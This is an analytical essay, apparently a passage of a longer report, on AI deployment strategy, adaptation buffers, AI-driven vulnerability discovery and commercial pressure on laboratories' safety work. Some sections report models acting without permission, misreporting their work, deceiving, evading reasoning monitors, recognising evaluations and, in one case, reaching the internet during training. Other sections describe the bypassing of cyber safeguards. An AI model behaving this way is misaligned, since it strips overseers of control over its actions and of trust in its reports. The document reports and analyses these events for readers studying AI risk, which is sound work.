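Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that restrictions on a dangerous capability tend to fail eventually. Each new leading model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of reproducing a given level of performance falls fast. She points out that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming laptop in a couple of years. A government that tried to keep such a capability from terrorists indefinitely would have to monitor more and more people.

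Even nuclear non-proliferation required inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. It also had the advantage that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a scarce physical material. Toner therefore wants governments and companies to build defences during the adaptation buffer, the time before a frontier capability becomes widely available. They can lengthen this buffer by modestly delaying the capability's spread, or by forecasting the capability and starting work before it arrives.

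A simple inequality shows how release policy affects the buffer. Suppose a capability becomes widely available *L* months after a laboratory first builds it. Defenders learn of it *S* months after it exists, and need *N* months to prepare. They are ready in time only if

*L* − *S* ≥ *N*.

If *L* is 12 months and *N* is 6 months, defenders who hear at once have six months to spare, while those who hear after nine months finish three months late. A good forecast makes *S* negative, which gives defenders even more time.

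Public release keeps *S* short, but it can also shorten *L*, because rivals can learn from a model's answers. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 29 million exchanges with Claude to extract its capabilities. A restricted release is meant to keep *S* short for defenders and *L* long for everyone else. Under a straight shot, *S* lasts as long as the laboratory keeps the capability secret. Secrecy does no harm if it delays the capability's spread by at least as much as it lengthens *S*, but a laboratory with close rivals can't count on that, because they may develop and release the same capability themselves.

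### Time available and time needed

The lag behind the frontier has recently been a matter of months. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months on its capabilities index. Kimi K3, launched in July 2026 by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, narrowed the gap with American models but generally did not match Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both only weeks old at the time. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* also placed new models from SpaceXAI and Meta just months behind. A general index can hide a longer lag in a particular skill, such as hacking, so these figures are only a rough guide to the buffer for any one skill.

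New frontier models also arrive while people are still adjusting to the old ones. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real remote-work projects. In October 2025 the best model completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard, and about eight months later Fable 5 completed 16.1%. Fable 5 still failed at most of the projects, but anyone who had judged AI by the earlier score would have needed to update their view.

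Laws and repairs take longer. The security company VulnCheck found that attackers who exploited a published software flaw took a median of 80 days to do so in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*. Organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers exploit, according to Moody's research reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October.

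| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| **Time available** | |
| Restricted preview of GPT-5.6 to public release | 13 days |
| Restricted launch of Claude Mythos Preview to public release of Fable 5 | 2 months |
| Publication of a software flaw to exploitation, where attackers exploited it (median, early 2026) | 80 days |
| **Time needed** | |
| Typical repair of an exploited software flaw | 3 months |
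| California's SB 53, from signature to effect | 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act, from passage by the legislature to effect in January 2027 | 18 months |
| EU AI Act, from ChatGPT's launch to duties on general-purpose models | 32 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to its first high-risk duties, now due in December 2027 | 80 months |

The comparison between 80 days and three months is less alarming than it looks because most flaws never cause harm. VulnCheck knew of 1,363 flaws that attackers had exploited, out of about 100,000 published in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Defenders would be much better off if they could tell which 1.4% to repair first.

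Companies also may not obey a law once it takes effect. SB 53 requires AI developers to publish transparency reports, and The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken it by releasing Grok 4.5 without publishing them. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of AI developers. Legislators can evidently act within a year or two of seeing a problem, but developers may release several frontier models in that time.

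Many businesses have not taken the first step of using AI. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they used it rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. Adoption is an imperfect measure of adaptation, because a firm may learn what AI can do by using it, but may also come to depend on a system it doesn't know how to check.

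### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to create an adaptation buffer in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead gave access to organisations responsible for critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The roughly 50 initial partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic expanded the programme to about 200 partners in June (Tolomia, 2026).

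The partners and Anthropic found flaws quickly, with more than 10,000 of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic wrote that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners. Anthropic thinks the programme's true impact is at least five times higher, but outsiders can't easily check what companies find in their own software.

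They can check more of Anthropic's work on open-source software, which anyone may inspect. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws by 22 May, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). When Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger in November, it listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes, he reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes over the previous two months, and Garrity called the numbers damning.

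These figures are less damning when measured against published findings alone, since most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that Anthropic has not made public. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counts 5,276 published findings after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, and 217 is about 4% of those. The ledger probably misses some fixes too, since Garrity himself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and it does not cover what partners repaired in their own products. But even 4% in seven months means that finding flaws faster had so far done little to speed up repairs to open-source software.

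People are the bottleneck. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It began letting open-source maintainers request scans and judge the results themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity.

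A published security fix can help attackers find a flaw before many defenders have received the fix. An Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in the Linux kernel that could let an attacker take over some servers without logging in. Developers corrected the main versions of the kernel in mid-October by changing four lines, and anyone could study that change to learn where the weakness was. Two of the biggest distributions, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). A security researcher found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature and saw scans that looked like attackers hunting for the flaw.

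The benefits of a head start also depend on whether those who have it can warn everyone else. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued in May that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. He encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to take the same approach.

The length of the head start is hard to establish. Fable 5, a version of the Mythos model with safeguards, became public on 9 June, 63 days after Glasswing began. By early July the Chinese security company 360 claimed to have built a tool equal to Mythos, though a company's own claim is weak evidence. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos was ever better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers already had comparable tools in April and there was little head start. The ledger gives his view some support,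 since its count of duplicates rose from two in September to well over 1,600 in November. Garrity had warned that other people would find the same flaws if Anthropic's reports sat too long.

So far attackers have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities that Garrity tracked. Glasswing might have removed the dangerous ones in time, or the vulnerabilities might never have been very dangerous. Nobody can tell which, because we don't know what would have happened in 2026 without the programme.

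### GPT-6 Astra and the price of an exploit

OpenAI also separated general access from access to dangerous capabilities. On 1 September 2026, it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later, it began giving the model to a limited set of organisations, ahead of ChatGPT subscribers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised wider access and looser cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI says it also added monitoring of the model's complete working sessions and an alignment test before broader internal use. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, these measures change the capability or who has it. They give society time to adapt, but people still have to repair vulnerable software.

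OpenAI has started on that as well. In mid-October it ran an automated search of the Linux kernel using an unreleased model specialised in cybersecurity. The search produced 948 working exploits that could give an ordinary user full control of a standard desktop system. The search cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploit, whereas the hacking contest Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for one. Hackaday reports that OpenAI is working with the kernel's developers to patch the most serious flaws first. Other contributors were also finding similar flaws, and patched more than 100 of them during the ten-day search.

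The cost of finding exploits with AI will probably fall. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability has dropped about 40-fold a year. At that rate, an exploit that costs $1,279 to find this year would cost about $32 to find next year, if there were still easy ones left to find. This is a good reason to use the strongest models for defence early.

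Finding and fixing software bugs is a weaker reason for public release, because OpenAI did this work with a model that the public could not use. A straight-shot laboratory could do the same by sending patches to developers, or by lending its model to a few of them, without selling anything. But it could not keep the capability entirely secret, because rivals and attackers would learn a great deal from a sudden flood of good bug reports.

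### The cost of hurried defence

By the autumn, defenders were struggling to keep up with the flaws AI had found. On 21 October, organisations around the world rushed to repair serious flaws that researchers had used AI to find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The US cybersecurity agency told operators to install the fixes or take their systems offline, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*. The Business Times reported that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

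Then, within six days in November, Microsoft 365 went down for nearly 24 hours, a network failure stopped every flight in the United States for more than four hours, bank customers couldn't get at their money, and the National Security Agency lost its classified internal network. No company or agency described any of these as an attack. Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity writer, called the period a "vulnpocalypse", but agreed that faulty updates probably explained most of it. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said that patches could briefly disrupt systems.

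AI-driven patching can explain only part of this. Microsoft traced its failure to a bug in a July update. The Transportation Secretary blamed the flight stoppage on a contractor replacing copper wiring with fibre, which is unrelated to software flaws. Lichtenberg notes that the number of published flaws has more than doubled in a year, but the number that need urgent patching hasn't grown much. The clearest danger is that organisations install emergency fixes in hours without testing them fully. *N* in the inequality above therefore depends only partly on effort, and engineers who cut it too far may cause the kind of failure they wanted to prevent.

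Firms that help companies recover from computer break-ins reportedly had a six-month backlog, according to a post by Perlroth reproduced in NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*. She gave no source for the figure. If it is even roughly right, many victims of a larger wave of attacks would have to recover without expert help.

### The US government as gatekeeper

In June 2026 the US government began to decide when people could use some models. When Anthropic had earlier widened Glasswing, it wrote that neither it nor any other developer that it knew of had safeguards strong enough to release such cyber capabilities generally (*Expanding Project Glasswing*). On 9 June it released Fable 5 with safeguards meant to block those capabilities. Amazon reportedly found a way round the safeguards, and on 12 June the government barred non-citizens from using both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't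 tell which users were US citizens, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic called the problem narrow and said that other public models gave attackers just as much help. It worked with the government on a better system for blocking such attempts, and the restrictions ended on 30 June. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, then released it to the public on 9 July. Before that release, the UK AI Security Institute took only hours to find methods that reliably defeated the model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it had then fixed them.

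These delays gave the companies time to improve their safeguards, but both lasted less than three weeks, so hospitals, banks and software maintainers had very little time to improve their own defences. The ban on foreigners may also have weakened defences, because it applied to security teams abroad as well as to attackers.

Both companies asked for a more predictable process. Lawfare criticised the existing one for its unknown standards, obscure rules and contested legal authority, and suggested that approval might depend as much on a company's relations with the government as on safety. It also pointed out that such reviews miss the risks of internal deployment. A straight-shot laboratory would keep its models internal until the end, so the reviews would miss them until then.

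### Has visible AI changed minds and laws?

The European Union's AI Act is fairly good evidence that society adapts to AI it can see and use. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT became popular, the European Parliament added rules for them to its 2023 version, and the final law kept a form of those rules. Researchers had been able to use GPT-3 for more than two years by then, but legislators seem to have responded to a product that they and their constituents could try.

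Expert and public opinion have changed too. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a letter warning that AI could transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did. The Center for AI Safety notes that some of the economists had previously been sceptical. The Pew Research Center found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. People may have formed that opinion from news reports, fear for their jobs or their own use of AI, and one survey cannot establish the cause.

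Concern does not easily become policy, however. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary in 2026 after political groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate spent heavily on the race. Some of the year's strongest warnings also came from unreleased AI. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in only because such AI had harmed another company. If developers promptly reported serious internal incidents, the public could learn some of the same things without the AI being released or harming anyone outside the company.

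### Complacency

Gradual exposure may also lead people to stop worrying. Each release that passes without disaster makes the next warning easier to dismiss, even if precautions prevented the disaster. Garrity's reaction to Glasswing shows how this might happen. He wondered whether Anthropic's warning was an overhyped marketing campaign. He also reasonably asked for evidence that the flaws matter to attackers, but a successful defence would leave very few attacks to serve as evidence.

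The November outages drew similar reassurances. Donald Trump told reporters that "things like that happen", and a wealth manager told Reuters that occasional failures would probably not change how most people managed their money. Both may be right about those failures, but people who get used to unexplained breakdowns may be slow to recognise the first one that AI causes.

Daily use can also weaken people's self-confidence. In an observational study of 2,000 Claude users, Anthropic found that users' sense of their own capabilities dipped slightly over six months, particularly among young adults. Zvi (thezvi), who reported the results, thought Claude had not affected the users much either way, and they were a highly selected group. Still, relying on a model does not obviously prepare people better to oversee a stronger one.

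The Pew survey counts against a strong version of this objection. Most Americans said AI was moving too fast, which would be unlikely if four years of chatbots had made the public complacent. Complacency seems a greater danger among decision-makers, who have to choose between risking a possible harm and accepting an immediate loss.

### Preparing for a much stronger system

A public that has adapted well to today's AI may still be unprepared for superintelligence. Toner limits her argument to misuse. She writes that people have long experience with new technologies that put more power into the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work for such machines. She also doubts that buffers would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

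OpenAI's chief scientist expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones. He is concerned that nobody is prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising this fast. OpenAI has practised iterative deployment for years, so his concern suggests that releases have not prepared people as quickly as the strategy requires. People might still have been even less prepared without them.

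In cryptography, a defence recently did carry over. In early December, US security agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography after what the agencies called recent advances. Zvi took this as a warning that AI will gain capabilities nobody had considered, though the details were still unclear when he wrote. Months of patching ordinary software flaws would be little help against a weakness in the encryption itself, but replacements were ready because mathematicians had spent years designing them to resist quantum computers that nobody had yet built.

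That preparation came from a forecast, and it protects against a different threat from the one its designers had in mind, as backups and spare capacity also do. Bernardi and colleagues also argue for this kind of resilience, recommending a general ability to notice and respond to new risks. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* says that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, which the Foundation now considers only one part of the task. The Foundation funds work on pandemics, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Most of this work could go ahead even if no laboratory released another model.

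Some defences against misaligned AI might also carry over from weak systems to strong ones. Rules that keep people in charge of high-stakes decisions would help against both, as long as those people could understand what they were approving. A superintelligence that could deceive or persuade them would make the rules ineffective even if everyone followed them. Iterative deployment can only partly prepare society for this, because it gives people practice with systems they can still usually catch misbehaving.

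### People who did not choose the risk

Under iterative deployment, society learns partly through harm to people who never agreed to take the risk. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a macro has chosen to use it, but the organisations that spies attacked with Claude Code had not. Nor have the people whose faces appear in sexual images made with open-weight models, a harm that Bernardi and colleagues cite as already happening. The New York Times has reported that the terrorist group Boko Haram uses AI to build weapons and plan attacks, and the group's victims may never have heard of the companies whose models it uses.

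A company that tests a new drug has to obtain volunteers' consent, submit to independent review and stop if the drug proves too dangerous. An AI developer cannot get consent from everyone its users might harm. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in how it develops, but using a product does not give anyone a vote on the next release. People who refuse to use ChatGPT can also still be targeted by those who misuse it. Elected governments could give the public some say through rules on release, if they made those rules openly and in advance.

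Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that a straight shot wouldn't have people's consent either, because the laboratory alone would decide when to expose everyone to a far more powerful system. Withholding useful AI also harms people it could have helped, and nobody asks them. These are fair points, but they justify early harms only if somebody learns from those harms. The developer has to look for victims outside its own conversations with users, and make changes when it finds them.

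Developers could also bear more of the cost. Bernardi and colleagues list compensation schemes among the remedies for cyberattacks. A developer that had to pay for damage its models helped cause would have a reason to find that damage early, and victims would receive compensation as well as a safer next model.

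## What selling products does to a laboratory's safety work

A company that practises iterative deployment has customers to keep and usually investors to repay. Sutskever told Patel that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them. He saw merit in a straight shot because a laboratory could insulate itself from the race and come out only when it was ready.

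### Four ways products could weaken safety

Commercial pressure could affect safety work by several routes, and each would leave different evidence.

| Route | How products could weaken safety | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Serving customers and building features use computing power and staff that safety work needs | Managers turn down safety researchers' requests and give the same resources to a product |
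| Launch dates | A date chosen for commercial reasons cuts testing short | Testers run out of time, and users then meet a fault that longer testing would have caught |
| Users' approval | Developers train models to do what customers like, even where that makes the models less safe | A new model pleases users more, does worse on safety, and goes on sale anyway |
| Investors | People who expect a return press managers to launch sooner or spend less on caution | Managers reverse a safety decision after investors object |

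A company may neglect safety for reasons unrelated to its products, so the neglect alone doesn't show that selling products caused it. A laboratory that denies its safety researchers computing power in order to train a stronger model might do the same if it sold nothing.

### Computing power and staff

Patel asked how SSI could tell its good ideas from its bad ones without the computing power of larger laboratories. Sutskever answered that the gap was smaller than it looked. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, far less than its rivals, but he said much of their computing power went to inference, which means running finished models for customers. The rivals also needed many engineers and salespeople, and had to devote much of their research to product features. He thought the resources they had left for other research were much closer to SSI's.

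Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had ever raised. Sutskever did not dispute the figure, but said OpenAI's effort was "fragmented" because it had more kinds of models and more projects competing for its computing power.

Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending mostly supports Patel. Epoch estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, and only $1.8 billion on inference. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors before the year ended, and Epoch had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. They also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. But training alone accounted for $3 billion, as much as SSI had raised by late 2025.

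Suppose SSI spent all of its $3 billion on computing, evenly over three years. It would have matched OpenAI's computing for superintelligence research in 2024 only if four-fifths of OpenAI's research computing had gone to unrelated work. That share seems high, even for a company with many projects.

Sutskever's argument may have become somewhat stronger since. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research computing at $9 billion for 2025. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. If these figures are right, research's share of OpenAI's computing spending fell from nearly three-quarters to a little over half. Serving customers probably took a larger share, but spending on research computing still nearly doubled.

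Sutskever also doubts that proving a new idea takes the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012, needed only two graphics chips. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips in any one experiment. Patel pointed out that other researchers adopted the transformer as it succeeded at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed.

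Exploration is also expensive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released. A competitor that learns what worked can skip much of the rest. SSI can't skip it if, as Sutskever says, it is pursuing a different approach.

Customers can strain a laboratory's computing supply. In September 2026, demand for GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI to stop taking new subscribers for its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Heavy users are a burden, since a subscriber who used that plan to its limit could later get GPT-6.2 Astra usage worth 17.7 times the plan's price at the rates OpenAI charges developers, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis quoted by Zvi. But OpenAI turned customers away to protect its service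 to existing subscribers, which does not show that safety researchers lost any computing power. The best evidence of such a loss comes from a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI more intelligent than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 both leaders left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25.

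Leike publicly explained his resignation, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which made crucial research harder and harder to do.

Six people familiar with the team's work said the team never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It got far less in the quarterly budgets, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

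OpenAI had never made clear what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said the team didn't know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or perhaps 1 or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's actual share at 1 to 2%, according to a second-hand summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that is right, OpenAI's conduct fitted only the third of these readings, and it closed the team long before the fourth year, when most of the total would have been due.

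OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman's first response to Leike, quoted by The Blaze, was that "he's right we have a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then wrote that safety needed a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that the company would emphasize testing the models it was developing much more than theorizing about future ones. So OpenAI's leaders may have withheld the chips partly because they thought Superalignment's research was less useful than such testing.

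The reporting is stronger evidence of the refusals than of the reason for them. The chips may have gone to ChatGPT, but they may also have gone to training stronger models, which SSI wants to do as fast as it safely can. Office politics probably mattered too. Five sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

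Sutskever founded a laboratory without products, while Leike joined Anthropic, which sells them. Leike's choice suggests that he objected more to how OpenAI set its priorities than to selling AI as such. In August, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left. If selling products drives away the people who would object to a hasty launch, the damage to safety work can last longer than any single budget.

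### Launch dates and shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time it allowed for safety testing. According to eight people the newspaper cited, staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models. GPT-4's testers had six months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relays the eight people's view that the tests had become less thorough, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester calling the change "reckless". OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

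Both accounts could be true. Software can repeat thousands of known tests in the time a person needs for a few, so a shorter testing period doesn't have to mean fewer tests. Automation helps less with faults that nobody has thought to test for, since expert testers need time with a model to notice odd behavior.

OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o less than two weeks after the report, but a lack of time was probably not the main problem. The company did not blame a deadline, and its testers had voiced doubts before the launch.

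Commercial pressure can also lead a company to build a smaller model. OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably decided against a larger run because it would have taken longer and the company was under market pressure to release something. If so, time pressure limited the model's training as well as any testing.

### The pauses of 2026

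OpenAI slowed down twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, despite strong commercial reasons not to. Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue, with $11.6 billion in the second quarter to OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Gulf News.

In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also postponed its largest planned training run, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Its reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early signs of how capable Astra would be at hacking. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety. Brockman later said that OpenAI had suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing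 its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A company with many product engineers can evidently reassign them in an emergency, but a laboratory of about 50 people could not do so on the same scale.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped letting them use tools internally. During the pause, it used AI agents to attack its own research environments. It resumed training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

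OpenAI had left a few services connected to the internet for purposes such as logging, and its agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI spent a vast amount of computing power on this work. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards.

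In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote in November that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. At $50 billion a year, all of OpenAI's computing costs about $1.5 billion over 11 days. That is a rough upper limit on the computing cost of the 11-day pause, because the pause affected only some of the computing and red-teaming used part of that. Lost time against rivals is harder to value. OpenAI also had a reason to emphasise the cost, since it was arguing for shared standards that would spare cautious companies a disadvantage.

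On 29 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model at a fifth of the price of its flagship. The release may have been sensible, since the danger had arisen in training. But it makes the pause better evidence that OpenAI would delay research for safety than that it would give up sales. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI announced the day before Sol's launch, is a better test of whether it would give up sales.

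### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and use it in ChatGPT and Codex. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users about its work.

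GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became hard, a fault that OpenAI calls laziness. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to choose between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. This is fairly good evidence that what customers want can conflict with safety. People who give a model a long task want it to finish, and training it to do so may also teach it to ignore limits that stand in the way.

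A straight-shot laboratory that wants AI to carry out its research would face the same trade-off even without customers, because it also needs models that persist, as OpenAI's long-running research model did.

The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to miss a commercial date. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of profit, because a model that ignores instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, and a business that used it for accounting might soon cancel its subscription. Holding back a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people would be stronger evidence.

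### What had changed by GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. By then it had expanded its monitoring for misalignment and strengthened the containment of models in training and evaluation. It also planned to limit versions with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group of approved users, according to passages from the system card (the safety document published with a model) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

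There is less evidence that the model itself had become safer. OpenAI reported that the model performed about as well on most alignment evaluations as GPT-6 Astra, the flagship released in September, but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI found it less resistant than before to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) and partly fixed this by adjusting its refusals.

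These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was probably an improvement on the shelved model, because it was about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and GPT-6.1 Astra had been more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. But honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, and GPT-6.2 Astra was still worse than GPT-6 Astra in at least one aspect of it. Jain had described the bar only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met it or OpenAI relied on better monitoring to compensate.

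thezvi is more pessimistic. He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because evaluations become more misleading as models improve and the task of controlling them becomes harder. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that it rated "High" for the ability to improve AI systems, so a failure to report problems honestly could affect the research behind later models.

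OpenAI had commercial reasons to release something by then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promoted the model's professional work and low cost, and announced a 20% cut to its token prices. The timing suggests, but doesn't show, that investors or a rival's listing influenced the decision. OpenAI had also had seven weeks to improve the model and its safeguards.

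Zvi found that the new model had become less useful in many ways and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. This could be a side effect of keeping the model within its limits, or an ordinary flaw.

### Can revenue and customers make AI safer?

The usual defence of selling AI is that revenue pays for safety research. OpenAI made this argument when it launched GPT-3, but the argument has become harder to apply literally. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, including the cost of paying staff in shares. Customers therefore covered roughly a third of its operating costs of about $19 billion. Investors and lenders had to cover most of the rest, though they were presumably more willing to do so because OpenAI had customers.

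The defence also depends on the company giving some of the money to safety research that would not otherwise happen. The Superalignment team's experience shows that the company may not do so. OpenAI did spend money this way in 2026, on red-teaming, but it was dealing with dangers that its own models had created.

Customers may help more directly by demanding reliability. OpenAI believes the safeguards it had built for its products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Selling GPT-6 Astra also created more safety work. When the model went on sale, OpenAI extended its misalignment monitoring to all outside use in which the model uses tools, which it said took significant computing power.

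But customers mostly demand protection for themselves. Models harmed Hugging Face in a test that no customer had ordered. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations, whose main interest was in avoiding such activity, about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Market pressure gives a company little reason to protect third parties like these unless they can sue it, regulators can punish it, or its customers care about its reputation.

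Selling products may also have drawn attention away from danger inside the laboratory. Altman acknowledged in September that earlier safety frameworks focused more on the deployment of finished models than on how companies develop them. According to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, OpenAI now prepares a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, before any frontier training run that it expects to make a model much more capable. A company that thinks of safety as a condition of launch can easily overlook what a model may do months before launch. A straight-shot laboratory has no launches to distract it, but it would still have to decide when its own research needed safeguards, with no customers or release process to prompt it.

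### Investors in laboratories without products

Altman seems to agree that investors can get in the way. He ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, citing safety, and told CNBC that he wanted to focus on the mission without the challenges of running a newly public company. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing, although it warned investors that AI could pose existential risks to humanity.

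There is little direct evidence of investors overturning a safety decision at either company. The closest case is Altman's reinstatement at OpenAI in November 2023. The Israeli business newspaper Globes credits investors with bringing him back, while Kahn emphasises a rebellion by OpenAI's staff. Accounts also differ on how much safety concerns contributed to the board's decision to dismiss him.

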